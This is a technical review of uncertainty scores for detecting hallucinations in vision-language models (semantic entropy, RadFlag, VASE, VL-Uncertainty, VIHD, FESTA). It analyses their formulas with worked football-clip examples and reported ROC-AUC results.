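A copy can also be so degraded that nobody could answer the question from it. Resolution is the clearest case in VideoHEDGE. Suppose a wide shot shows 60 metres of pitch across 128 pixels. Each pixel covers 47 centimetres, so a 22-centimetre football is less than half a pixel wide. If the same shot is 656 pixels wide, the ball is a little over two pixels wide. A model that recognises a shot in the larger clip but not in the smaller one may be responding sensibly to the loss of the ball.

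Gautam and colleagues measured how correctness varied with resolution for a model fine-tuned on football clips. Of 1,460 event labels, the automatic judge accepted 314 at about 128 × 72 pixels, 893 at the default of about 416 × 234, and 941 at the highest resolution. Lost evidence probably explains much of the fall at the lowest resolution, but the model may also perform poorly on pictures that small even when a person could still recognise the event.

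Dropping frames had much less effect. Four frames spaced evenly over a five-second clip are 1.25 seconds apart, so a contact lasting 0.2 seconds has only a 16% chance of appearing in one of them. With 24 frames, the chance is 96%. Yet the judge accepted 860 event labels with 4 frames and 893 with 24. For the open-ended questions, it accepted 654 answers with 4 frames and 646 with 24. Perhaps most of these questions can be answered from events that last longer, such as players lining up for a corner. Or the model may make little use of brief contacts even when the frames show them. Individual answers could also have changed in opposite directions, leaving the totals similar.

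The number of answers a distortion changes is a poor measure of how much evidence it removes. In VLM-RobustBench, covering the centre of the picture with a large block lowered the MMBench accuracy of one model, Molmo2-4B, by 9.0 points, while enlarging the picture sixfold lowered it by 33.1 points. The block hides part of the scene, but enlargement by interpolation hides nothing unless the picture is then cropped or shrunk to fit the model's input.

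Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions with no picture at all, which gives a better baseline for comparison. Average accuracy fell by about 47 points on MMBench and 12 on MMMU-Pro. Sixfold enlargement, the most harmful distortion, removed about two-thirds of the benefit of having a picture on MMBench, so some usable evidence remained. For one model on MMMU-Pro, strong elastic distortion and sixfold enlargement each lowered accuracy slightly below its level with no picture, which means the distorted pictures were misleading the model, not just giving it too little information.

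When a distortion removes the evidence, the best answer is "I can't tell", but an uncertainty score based on changed answers treats this as instability. Suppose a model correctly answers "penalty" for the original clip. For ten badly blurred copies, it answers "penalty" four times and "I can't tell" six times. The score counts six changed answers, the same as if the model had guessed other events those six times. A model that guessed "penalty" for every copy would be scored as perfectly certain. In VLM-RobustBench, the models had no option to answer "I can't tell" because the prompt asked for only the letter of the correct answer.

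Some researchers blur pictures because blur should increase uncertainty. In *BEiTScore++*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) trained a model that rates how well a caption fits a picture and predicts an interval in which a human rating should fall. A good caption might get a rating of 0.8 with an interval from 0.7 to 0.9. The width of the interval measures uncertainty, and the model produces it in a single pass, without comparing answers to several copies of the picture. Gomes and colleagues blurred pictures to make the input more ambiguous and found that uncertainty increased under moderate blur.

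VL-Uncertainty also blurs pictures, but to estimate how uncertain the model was about the original. The blur therefore has to leave the evidence for the answer readable. Otherwise the blur itself adds uncertainty to the score, and a correct answer can look doubtful only because the blurred copies were hard to read.

People can check whether a distortion is fair by answering the same questions about the distorted copies. If they disagree or can't tell, the copies are too degraded to count against the model. VLM-RobustBench compares models with each other but not with people, so it can't show how many of the changed answers a careful viewer would have changed too. Checking every copy by hand would defeat the purpose of an automatic method, but checking a sample of each question type once per distortion would be enough to rule out the worst combinations of question type and distortion.

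## How are varied answers turned into an uncertainty score?

The model answers the question about each copy, producing a list of short texts. The score comes from grouping the answers that mean the same thing and measuring how the answers are spread over the groups. Choices in both steps can change the score even when the answers stay the same.

If we sample answers as Gautam and colleagues do in HEDGE, a model could give the following 21 answers about the football clip. The first, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, is called the baseline answer, and the other 20 are sampled at a temperature of 1.

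| Input | Answers |
|---|---|
| Original clip, low temperature | "corner kick" |
| Original clip, ten samples | "corner kick" (5), "corner kick for the red team" (1), "free kick" (4) |
| Ten distorted copies | "corner kick" (5), "free kick" (3), "no event" (2) |

The remaining steps use only the text of the answers, so they can't use the clip to correct grouping mistakes.

### Grouping answers by meaning

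An answer cluster is a group of answers that mean the same thing, even if they are worded differently. A person would sort the ten samples from the original clip into two clusters, one with the six "corner kick" answers and one with the four "free kick" answers. HEDGE includes two ways to do this sorting automatically.

One way to group answers is by mutual entailment. A text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and two answers join if each entails the other. Gautam and colleagues test this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether the first text in a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They also merge chains, so if A joins B and B joins C, all three form one cluster, although a filter keeps contradictory answers apart. In VL-Uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues use the same two-way test but check entailment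 with a large language model.

Requiring mutual entailment can separate answers that differ only in detail. "Corner kick for the red team" entails "corner kick", but "corner kick" doesn't entail that the red team took it. A strict test therefore puts the longer answer in its own cluster, and the ten samples split 5 to 4 to 1 instead of 6 to 4. Their entropy, defined below, rises from 0.67 to 0.94, although the six answers it separated all name the same event.

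The other way uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. Gautam and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They join two answers if their similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$.

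This method can merge answers that contradict each other, because texts can have similar embeddings when they just share words or a topic. "Corner kick" and "free kick" share a word, and both restart play. If their similarity were 0.86, a threshold of 0.85 would merge all ten samples into one cluster with an entropy of 0. A threshold of 0.9 would keep the two answers in separate clusters and leave the entropy at 0.67.

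The rule that Gautam and colleagues print may have another problem. It links two answers if their similarity reaches the threshold or if one is among the other's nearest neighbours. Read literally, the second condition links nearest neighbours however dissimilar they are. A single "no event" answer among nine "corner kick" answers would then be grouped with them, which would hide the only disagreement.

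Setting the threshold also requires labelled data. Gautam and colleagues search between 0.8 and 0.99 for the value with the highest ROC-AUC, which they can calculate only if they know which answers are hallucinations. Their NLI model needs no such tuning, and they warn that this makes comparisons between the two methods uneven. They report choosing the threshold on a validation split and keeping it fixed for the test. But the example code on their software package's PyPI page, *A utility library for dataset generation and clustering*, tunes the threshold on a handful of test questions and then calculates ROC-AUC on the same answers. The code is only a demonstration, but using it for an evaluation would somewhat inflate the result.

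Very short answers are hard to cluster with either method, because "yes" means little without the question. Gautam and colleagues therefore also tried adding the question to each answer before clustering. The shared question makes the texts more alike, which can hide differences between the answers. When one model gave very short answers about radiology scans, adding the question lowered the ROC-AUC of semantic entropy from 0.78 to 0.65 with embeddings but left it at about 0.77 with NLI.

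The two methods also differ in cost. Testing every pair of $m$ answers in both directions takes $m(m-1)$ runs of the NLI model. That is 420 runs for the 21 answers above and 3,660 for the 61 answers in HEDGE's largest setting. The encoder needs only one run per answer, so 21 or 61, after which comparing the embeddings is cheap. In the notation that Gautam and colleagues use in VideoHEDGE, where $n$ is the total number of answers, the costs are

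$$O(n^2\,T_{\text{NLI}})\quad\text{and}\quad O(n\,T_{\text{enc}})+O(n^2 d).$$

Here $T_{\text{NLI}}$ and $T_{\text{enc}}$ are how long one run of each model takes, and $d$ is the number of values in an embedding. Removing duplicate answers first can avoid many model runs. The 21 answers contain only four different wordings, so 12 runs of the NLI model are enough. Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so removing duplicates avoids fewer runs.

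### Semantic entropy and RadFlag

Semantic entropy (SE) is the entropy that Wang and colleagues calculated for the labels of a pixel, applied to answer clusters. With $p_j$ for the share of answers in cluster $j$,

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j.$$

The entropy is 0.67 for the ten samples from the original clip, which have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30.

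Gautam and colleagues credit Farquhar and colleagues with developing semantic entropy for text-only models, where there was no picture to distort. In both HEDGE and VideoHEDGE, SE still uses only samples from the original input. The same is true of RadFlag, a score from work on medical vision-language models. It is the share of those samples that fall outside the baseline answer's cluster:

$$\text{RadFlag}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_0],$$

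where $n$ is the number of samples from the original, $c_i$ is the cluster of sample $i$, $c_0$ is the cluster of the baseline answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four of the ten samples are free kicks, so RadFlag is 0.4.

SE does not use the baseline answer, so it can be low when the samples consistently contradict the answer that the user would receive. If the baseline answer were "corner kick" and all ten samples were "free kick", SE would be 0 and RadFlag would be 1. But RadFlag doesn't distinguish between four samples that contradict the baseline with the same answer and four that contradict it with different answers. SE would be 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

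The scores discussed in this section use different answers:

| Score | Baseline answer | Samples from the original | Answers to distorted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE, as used in HEDGE | no | yes | no |
| RadFlag, as used in HEDGE | yes | yes | no |
| VASE | no | yes | yes |
| VL-Uncertainty | no | no | yes, with the question reworded |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | no | no | yes |

VASE (Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy) contrasts how the answers spread over the clusters with and without distortion.

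The formulas for SE and RadFlag don't use the answers from distorted copies, but both scores can improve with a larger distortion budget because HEDGE then also takes more samples from the original. The distorted-copy answers can still affect the scores indirectly, because HEDGE clusters all 21 answers together. If a distorted copy produced "kick from beside the corner flag", an embedding method might link it to both "corner kick" and "free kick". The two clusters would merge, and SE would fall from 0.67 to 0 even though the samples from the original hadn't changed.

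### The cluster-mass formula in HEDGE

The calculations above count every answer equally, but HEDGE weights each one by its likelihood under the model. It records $\log\ell_i$, the mean log-probability of the tokens in answer $i$. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, $\ell_i$ is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.9\times0.4}=0.6$. Using the mean keeps long answers from counting less just because they have more tokens.

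A common way to compute a cluster's weight, or mass, is to add up the likelihoods of its answers and divide by the total for all clusters. LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty measures for language models, can either add up likelihoods or use each cluster's share of the answers (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*).

Adding up the likelihoods of repeated samples counts probability twice, because a likely answer adds more per sample and also appears in more samples. Suppose the model gives "corner kick" a probability of 0.6 and "free kick" 0.4, and ten samples split 6 to 4. The summed likelihoods are 3.6 and 1.6, which normalize to 69% and 31% instead of 60% and 40%. LM-Polygraph has an option to count each distinct response only once, which avoids the double counting.

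The formula printed in both HEDGE and VideoHEDGE goes further. With $r_i=\ell_i/\max_k\ell_k$ for the likelihood of an answer relative to the most likely one, the mass of cluster $j$ is

$$s_j=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{i:\,c_i=j} r_i\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(\sum_{i:\,c_i=m} r_i\right)}.$$

The sum inside the exponential is already a sum of likelihoods, so dividing it by the total would be enough to get each cluster's mass. Exponentiating it first exaggerates the difference between the clusters. If all ten samples are equally likely, every $r_i$ is 1, and the sums are 6 for corner kick and 4 for free kick. The masses are then $e^6/(e^6+e^4)=0.88$ and 0.12, and the entropy is 0.37 instead of the 0.67 it would be without exponentiating.

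For two clusters, the masses depend only on the difference between the sums. Doubling the number of answers at the same proportions doubles this difference, so the entropy falls even though the model is no more consistent than before:

| Equally likely answers | Split | Entropy from plain shares | Entropy from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
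| 20 | 12 to 8 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 18 to 12 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Gautam and colleagues do not report these entropies. They come from putting equal likelihoods into the printed formula by hand.

Entropy from plain shares also depends somewhat on the number of answers, because a small sample can miss a rare one. If the model would answer "no event" 10% of the time, ten samples have a 35% chance of containing no such answer. But as the sample grows, entropy from plain shares settles at a value that reflects the model's answer distribution, while entropy from the printed formula goes to zero whenever one cluster stays clearly larger than the others. With the printed formula, a user who distrusts answers scoring above 0.2 would flag the clip after ten samples and accept it after twenty.

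This matters less for ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The printed formula and plain shares put the questions in the same order if every question has the same number of equally likely answers in at most two clusters. With more clusters, they can disagree. Suppose the answers for one clip split 6 to 4 and those for another split 7 to 1 to 1 to 1. Plain shares give 0.67 and 0.94, so the second clip looks more uncertain. The printed formula gives 0.37 and 0.05, which reverses the order.

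The extra exponential may be a notation error. Programs often store the logarithm of a summed likelihood to avoid rounding problems, then exponentiate it to recover the sum. If the printed formula had a logarithm in front of each inner sum, the outer exponential would cancel it and leave the usual masses. The same formula appears in both papers, but Gautam and colleagues could have copied it from one to the other.

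The published results do not show which version Gautam and colleagues used. With one sample from the original, they report a ROC-AUC of 0.50 for SE under every prompt and both clustering methods. One sample forms one cluster, so if SE counts only clusters that contain samples from the original, it is 0 for every question under either formula, and the ranking is no better than chance. The result is evidence against one reading of the formula, in which a cluster found only among the other answers still gets a mass. The sum for such a cluster is 0 and $e^0=1$, so a single "corner kick" alongside two clusters with no samples from the original would have an entropy of 0.98. SE would then vary with the number of clusters, and its ROC-AUC would be exactly 0.50 only by coincidence.

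The printed formula alone therefore doesn't show that the reported results depend on the number of samples in this way. According to the released package's PyPI description, the reference implementations of the uncertainty measures are in `hedge_bench/algorithms.py`. Anyone comparing SE values across sample sizes should check there whether the code exponentiates the sums. The question also affects VASE, which starts from the same masses, but not RadFlag, which only counts answers.

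### Entropy after distorting image and question together

Zhang and colleagues calculate VL-Uncertainty's score only from answers to blurred images paired with reworded questions. They cluster the answers and apply the same entropy formula as above, with $p(c_i)$ for the probability of cluster $i$. If ten such pairs gave five corner kicks, three free kicks and two "no events", and each cluster's probability were its share of the answers, the score would be 1.03. They predict a hallucination whenever the score exceeds a threshold they choose.

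The distortions range from light to heavy, but the entropy doesn't depend on this order. Eight answers of "corner kick" and two of "free kick" give an entropy of 0.50 whether the two free kicks come from the lightest or the heaviest distortions. The first case seems more worrying, because a slight distortion was enough to change the answer. SPUQ's weights, by contrast, depend on how much the input changed.

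Distorting the question as well as the image makes the score harder to interpret. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the question or the image has more influence on the clusters. It combines every rewording of a question with every noisy copy of its image, clusters the answers and calculates two percentages for each cluster. Text purity is the share of a cluster's answers that come from its most common rewording, and image purity is the share that come from its most common noisy copy. Suppose eight rewordings and eight noisy copies give 64 answers, and one cluster consists of the eight answers to a single rewording. Its text purity is 100% and its image purity is 12.5%, which suggests that the wording produced the cluster.

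Text purity, averaged over clusters of different sizes, was higher than image purity for all four models tested. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-VL (54% versus 39%) and smallest for Gemma3 (37% versus 35%). Huy and colleagues conclude that a score based on both kinds of change mostly measures sensitivity to the prompt.

That conclusion is plausible for their set-up, but it depends on how strong the two changes are. On one dataset, rewording moved the combined embedding of image and question about five times as far as the noise did (0.056 versus 0.012). Stronger noise would probably have narrowed the gap, and VL-Uncertainty uses blur that ranges from light to heavy. The comparison is also fair only if there are as many rewordings as noisy copies. Even if neither change had any effect, a grid with four rewordings and eight noisy copies would give a text purity of 25% and an image purity of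 12.5%.

### Measuring how far apart the answers are

Entropy depends on how many answers fall into each cluster, but not on how different the clusters are. An even split between "corner kick" and "free kick" gives an entropy of 0.69, the same as an even split between "corner kick" and "no event". *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) argues that semantic entropy works less well as models give longer answers, because it ignores how similar answers are within and between clusters. The paper proposes an alternative that uses the similarity of every pair of answers.

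Huy and colleagues object that comparing every pair also counts differences in wording. Suppose five answers are "corner kick", five are "a corner", and the distance between the two wordings is 0.1. The average distance over all pairs is about 0.06, although the answers mean the same. Differences within a cluster probably matter more when the answers are long. Two event labels in the same cluster usually differ only in wording, but two long descriptions can agree on the event and still differ about who took the kick or what happened next.

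Visual Semantic Entropy, the method that Huy and colleagues propose, measures distances only between clusters. It adds mild Gaussian noise to ten copies of the image, keeps the question fixed and samples one answer for each copy at a temperature of 1. It then clusters the answers and chooses a prototype for each cluster, the answer with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster. If $w_k$ is the share of answers in cluster $k$ and $d(p_k,p_{k'})$ is the distance between two prototypes, the score is

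$$\tilde u=\sum_{k\neq k'} w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'}).$$

The score is the average distance between the prototypes for two answers drawn at random with replacement, and it is not an entropy, despite the method's name. Two answers from the same cluster contribute zero.

For the ten distorted copies in the football example, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose "corner kick" and "free kick" are 0.4 apart and "no event" is 0.9 from both. Counting each pair in both orders, the score is

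$$2\,(0.5\times0.3\times0.4+0.5\times0.2\times0.9+0.3\times0.2\times0.9)\approx0.41.$$

With these distances, an even split between "corner kick" and "free kick" gives 0.20, and an even split between "corner kick" and "no event" gives 0.45. The lower score for the first split makes sense if confusing two restarts is a smaller mistake than missing the event. But VideoHEDGE's judge counts "free kick" as wrong whenever the label is "corner kick", so if models most often confuse similar events, the distance weighting could give low scores to many wrong answers.

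How much this matters depends on the distance measure. Huy and colleagues use an NLI model for the distances. If the distance is one minus the probability of entailment, incompatible answers such as "corner kick" and "free kick" may be almost 1 apart. With all distances equal to 1, the score becomes

$$\tilde u=1-\sum_k w_k^2,$$

which is simply the chance that two randomly drawn answers fall into different clusters. For the football example, that is 0.62. The score then carries much the same information as entropy from plain shares, and the distance weighting adds little.

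Huy and colleagues also tested whether using distorted copies matters more than the choice of score, using three models on AOKVQA, a set of image questions that require general knowledge. Sampling from noisy copies instead of the original image raised the ROC-AUC of semantic entropy by 0.041 to 0.059. Replacing semantic entropy with prototype distances on the same noisy copies added only 0.003 to 0.022, so most of the improvement on these questions came from distorting the image.

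## Does a changed answer show doubt, or show that the model used the image?

Suppose a model answers "corner kick" for the original clip and "free kick" for a distorted copy. The change may mean that the model was unsure about the original. But it may also be a good sign that the model used the clip, because a model that ignored it would be expected to give the same answer both times. Researchers have built scores on both ideas, and these scores can rank the same clips in opposite orders.

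In VL-Uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues take a changed answer as a sign of doubt, and explain this with the example of a near-sighted person. Such a person is probably sure what an object is if they recognise the same thing with and without glasses, and probably unsure if they see something different without them. In Uncertainty-o, Zhang and colleagues draw the same inference for video, audio and 3D point clouds.

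A change under distortion may instead be evidence that the original answer was grounded, meaning that it depended on the image. A very near-sighted patient who can recite the bottom line of an eye chart without glasses has probably memorised it. Similarly, if a model still answers "corner kick" when the clip is only a grey blur, the answer must come from something other than the clip. It may come from a language prior, a tendency to give the answer that usually follows such a question in the training text.

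A changed answer can show either doubt or that the model used the image, depending on how much evidence the distortion removes. If the relevant detail is still visible, the change suggests that the model was unsure of its answer. If the detail is no longer visible at all, the change suggests that the model had relied on the image.

A test in VL-Uncertainty gives some support to the view that a changed answer shows doubt. Zhang and colleagues put 218 free-form questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and counted how often their uncertainty score correctly classified its answers as right or wrong. The score classified 72.5% correctly when they sampled answers without distorting the input, 74.3% when they reworded the question, 77.1% when they blurred the image, and 82.1% when they did both. When they replaced blur with other image distortions, random erasing and cropping did worst, at 64.7% and 67.4%. Both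 can remove the evidence needed to answer, so they should do worse if this view is right.

But noise and changes of brightness or contrast, which usually preserve the evidence in the image, reached only 71.6% to 73.9%. If these tests also reworded the question, as the test that reached 82.1% did, distorting the image added nothing to the rewording. The fixed threshold may partly explain the lower scores. Zhang and colleagues flagged an answer if the entropy exceeded 1, which with five answers happens only if no three agree. A mild distortion could therefore change one or two answers without raising the entropy above 1.

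### How VASE combines clean and distorted answers

Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed VASE, the best-known score based on the grounding reading, for questions about medical scans. In *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, they explain why it is hard to choose how strongly to distort the image. Mild distortions preserve the diagnosis but may not affect a model that relies on language priors. Strong distortions are more likely to affect the model but can destroy the features needed for a diagnosis.

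Their solution compares two sets of answers. They get the first by asking about mildly changed copies of the image: crops that keep at least 90% of the area, rotations of up to 10°, shifts of up to 10%, and brightness and contrast factors between 0.8 and 1.2. They get the second by adding Gaussian and Poisson noise to the image. In HEDGE and VideoHEDGE, Gautam and colleagues use the unaltered input for the first set and apply all their distortions in the second. The formula is the same in both cases, so the examples below call the first set "clean".

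Let $P$ be the vector of cluster shares for the clean answers and $P'$ the vector for the distorted-copy answers, with the same clusters in the same order. VASE is

$$\mathrm{VASE}=H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(P+\alpha(P-P'))\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\alpha$ sets how much the difference counts. Liao and colleagues use $\alpha=1$, so the vector inside the softmax is $2P-P'$. An answer that loses share when the image gets worse has a positive difference and gains weight. The softmax function then turns each value $v_j$ into the share $e^{v_j}/\sum_m e^{v_m}$, which makes all the shares positive and their sum 1.

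Liao and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "right lower lobe" and "right middle lobe" similar probabilities for the original and the distorted image. They infer that both answers come mainly from language priors, and expect the subtraction to reduce this influence. A later version of their paper, which renames the method UniVRSE, describes the contrast as suppressing answers whose probability stays the same. This suppression is only relative. If $P$ and $P'$ are equal for an answer, its value in the formula doesn't change, and it loses weight only if other answers gain.

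Suppose nine of ten clean answers are "corner kick" and one is "free kick", so $P=(0.9,0.1)$. If the answers for the distorted copies have the same split, $2P-P'$ is also $(0.9,0.1)$. Softmax turns this into about $(0.69,0.31)$, and its entropy, which is the score, is 0.62. If the distorted answers split evenly, $2P-P'$ is $(1.3,-0.3)$, softmax gives $(0.83,0.17)$, and the score is 0.45. If they reverse the original split, $2P-P'$ is $(1.7,-0.7)$ and the score is 0.29.

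With these clean answers, VASE therefore falls as the distorted-copy answers move away from "corner kick", which fits the grounding reading. The clip whose answers reversed gets the lowest uncertainty of the three, whereas a score based on the doubt reading would give it the highest.

### New clusters reverse the effect

The score can also rise when answers change. Softmax gives some weight even to a cluster that contains no clean answers, so each new cluster among the distorted-copy answers can add entropy. The effect is largest when all the clean answers agree:

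| Clean answers | Distorted-copy answers | VASE |
|---|---|---|
| 9 corner kick, 1 free kick | 9 corner kick, 1 free kick | 0.62 |
| 9 corner kick, 1 free kick | 5 corner kick, 5 free kick | 0.45 |
| 9 corner kick, 1 free kick | 1 corner kick, 9 free kick | 0.29 |
| 10 corner kick | 10 corner kick | 0 |
| 10 corner kick | 9 corner kick, 1 free kick | 0.54 |
| 10 corner kick | 10 free kick | 0.19 |
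| 10 corner kick | 2 corner kick, 2 each of four other events | 1.14 |

When the ten clean answers are identical, one changed answer out of ten raises the score from 0 to 0.54. If all ten change to "free kick", the score falls to 0.19. Neither reading explains why one changed answer should produce a higher score than ten.

The table also shows a problem with the rationale for VASE, which fails to detect the clearest case of a language prior. If a model answers "corner kick" every time, whatever the clip shows, all its answers form one cluster and VASE is 0, the lowest possible score. Comparing answers to clean and distorted clips can reveal a language prior only if the answers already vary.

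In VideoHEDGE, Gautam and colleagues describe VASE as high when the model's beliefs are "both uncertain and unstable" under changes to the video. That fits the last row of the table but not the first three, where more instability gives a lower score. In the earlier football example, instability raises the score only because it creates a third cluster. The clean answers split 6 to 4 between "corner kick" and "free kick", and the distorted copies gave five corner kicks, three free kicks and two "no events". Computed from plain shares, VASE is 1.04. If the two "no event" answers had been "free kick" instead, it would be 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 for no change.

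Whether VASE treats a changed answer as doubt or as a sign that the model used the image thus depends in practice on how often distorted copies produce answers that never occurred with the clean image. Such answers are probably common when free-form answers are sampled at a high temperature, and less common with yes-or-no questions. A strict entailment test can also raise VASE by putting "corner kick for the red team" and "corner kick" in separate clusters, even though both describe the same event.

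### The original results

Liao and colleagues tested VASE on two medical models, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med. They used 12,143 open-ended questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-Diff-VQA and 200 about radiology images from VQA-RAD. To label the answers, they used GREEN, a model that compares an answer with the reference and counts matching findings and errors. The ROC-AUCs were:

| Model and questions | SE | RadFlag | VASE |
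|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 0.865 | 0.858 | 0.878 |
| CheXagent, VQA-RAD | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 0.748 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| LLaVA-Med, VQA-RAD | 0.636 | 0.612 | 0.667 |

VASE had the highest ROC-AUC in all four cases, beating the better of the other two scores by 0.011 to 0.032. The larger gains were measured on only 200 questions. If about half of those answers were wrong, each ROC-AUC has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, although the differences between scores are somewhat more precise because the scores were compared on the same questions.

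Liao and colleagues also tested the parts of VASE separately, using CheXagent and the chest X-rays. Semantic entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.865 for the original images, 0.863 for mildly altered copies and 0.857 for strongly altered ones. Contrasting the answers for clean images with those for noisy ones raised the ROC-AUC to 0.874, and adding the mild changes raised it to 0.878. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model is insensitive to mild changes because it relies too much on language priors. This may be true of CheXagent, but it doesn't hold for vision-language models in general, since Huy and colleagues improved semantic entropy on everyday image questions just by adding mild noise.

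It is also hard to attribute the gain from the contrast to measuring whether the model used the image. VASE uses a second set of answers, which ordinary semantic entropy lacks, and softmax makes its score depend more on the number of clusters. A fairer comparison would pool the answers from the clean and distorted copies and calculate their ordinary semantic entropy. If that did equally well, the subtraction would be unnecessary. Liao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

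The UniVRSE version has broader tests, with three medical models and four sets of image questions. UniVRSE had a higher ROC-AUC than semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, by about 0.02 on average. The exception was MedGemma on the chest X-rays, where both methods were close to chance (0.520 and 0.524).

UniVRSE also handles written radiology reports. A language model splits a report into single claims and writes a question for each. UniVRSE then scores each claim as an answer to its question. On two sets of reports, this improved on semantic entropy by 0.013 to 0.053.

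The later version also replaces GREEN with a new labelling method called ALFA. In a manual check of 100 answers per dataset, GREEN labelled 93 correctly for radiology but only 76 for pathology, while ALFA labelled 99 and 93 correctly. The original VASE results used only radiology, where GREEN was fairly reliable.

### Hiding the parts of the image that the model uses

Noise affects the whole image, including parts that have nothing to do with the question. *VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead intervenes inside the model. A vision-language model converts an image into visual tokens, most of which represent a small part of it. While the model writes an answer, attention weights determine how much each token contributes. VIHD selects the run of consecutive layers, half the model's total, that gives the image the most attention. In those layers, it masks the 10% of visual tokens that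 receive the most attention.

Chen and colleagues sample ten normal answers and ten with masking, cluster them, and calculate the cosine similarity between the two vectors of cluster shares. If the similarity is at least 0.95, they average the vectors. Otherwise, they use $2P-P'$, as in VASE. In both cases, they apply softmax to the result and calculate the entropy.

Suppose the normal answers again split 9 to 1. If the masked answers split the same way, the score is 0.62. If they split 7 to 3, the similarity is 0.96, so VIHD averages the two and the score rises to 0.65. If they split 6 to 4, the similarity is 0.89, so VIHD uses the contrast and the score falls to 0.50. VIHD therefore treats a small shift as a sign of doubt and a larger one as a sign of grounding. Chen and colleagues reason that answers to general questions, such as which type of scan an image is, should survive masking,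 while answers to detailed questions may not. They assume that a large shift means masking has caused new hallucinations, which they subtract. This is plausible, but because the switch is abrupt, one more changed answer can lower the score considerably.

VIHD had a higher ROC-AUC than VASE for both medical models on all three datasets, by 0.017 to 0.120. With the model Hulu-4B, RadFlag had a ROC-AUC of exactly 0.500 on every dataset, so it probably gave every question the same score, most likely because the model's samples from the original image always agreed with its baseline answer. Semantic entropy was also close to chance, at 0.47 to 0.51 on VQA-RAD and VQA-Med-2019, but VASE reached 0.66 to 0.77 across the three datasets.

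If that explanation is right, the useful information came from answers to altered images, and it must have come largely from changed answers showing doubt, despite the rationale for VASE. Questions whose answers never changed form a single cluster and score 0, so VASE ranks them as the safest. A ROC-AUC well above 0.5 then means that changed answers were more often wrong.

The ablations for VIHD also support this. On open-ended VQA-RAD questions, masking alone, apparently scored with ordinary semantic entropy, raised the ROC-AUC from 0.51 to 0.80. Adding the rule that switches between averaging and contrast improved it by only 0.003, and choosing the right layers brought it to 0.83. The rule helped more when the test included yes-or-no questions, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.68 to 0.76. The contrast may matter more for these questions because their answers usually form only two clusters.

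The results also depended on which part of the image Chen and colleagues hid. On VQA-RAD, masking the tokens with the most attention gave a ROC-AUC 0.074 higher than masking random ones, and masking those with the least attention had little effect. VIHD takes about as long as VASE, 11.6 seconds per question, but it requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send questions to a commercial model can't use it.

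### Deciding in advance which answers should change

*FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) creates two kinds of altered input, one that should leave the answer the same and one that should change it, so a changed answer doesn't have to be interpreted after the fact. The method is currently limited to multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a car and a cat and asked, "Is the car to the left of the cat?" Bhattacharya and colleagues make an equivalent input by rewording the question and altering the picture slightly, for example with noise, mild blur, a small rotation or conversion to greyscale. They make a complementary input by reversing the relation, so the question becomes "Is the car to the right of the cat?" They avoid the word "not" because language models often handle negation badly.

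If the original answer is $\hat y$, the uncertainty score is

$$U=-\ln q_{\text{eq}}(\hat y)-\ln\big(1-q_{\text{comp}}(\hat y)\big),$$

where $q_{\text{eq}}(\hat y)$ and $q_{\text{comp}}(\hat y)$ are the shares of equivalent and complementary inputs for which the model gives that same answer. The first term is 0 if the answer never changes when it should stay the same, and the second is 0 if it always changes when it should.

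For vision-language models, Bhattacharya and colleagues create 56 equivalent inputs by combining 14 versions of the picture with 4 versions of the question, and they create another 56 complementary inputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the original question and to all 56 equivalent inputs. If it also answers "yes" to 42 of the 56 complementary inputs, the first term is 0 and the second is $-\ln(14/56)$, or 1.39. An entropy score based only on equivalent inputs would be 0, indicating complete certainty, even though the model's answers usually place the car on both sides of the cat. If the model instead answers "yes" to only six complementary inputs, the total is 0.11.

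Ordinary entropy wouldn't work for the complementary inputs either, because it is 0 both when all 56 answers change, which is the ideal result, and when none do, which is the worst. When Bhattacharya and colleagues replaced their formula with entropy, the average ROC-AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.68 on one benchmark and from 0.88 to 0.54 on another.

These benchmarks were BLINK, with 143 questions about spatial relations, and VSR, with 100. Averaged over five models, the best competing methods reached 0.69 and 0.62. One of these calculated the entropy of the model's answers across altered pictures and reworded questions, treating changed answers as a sign of doubt. FESTA also did well with audio, using 60 inputs of each kind and 300 questions about the order, duration and number of sounds. Its average ROC-AUCs for the three tasks were 0.89, 0.77 and 0.77, compared with 0.71, 0.59 and 0.58 for the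 best competing methods.

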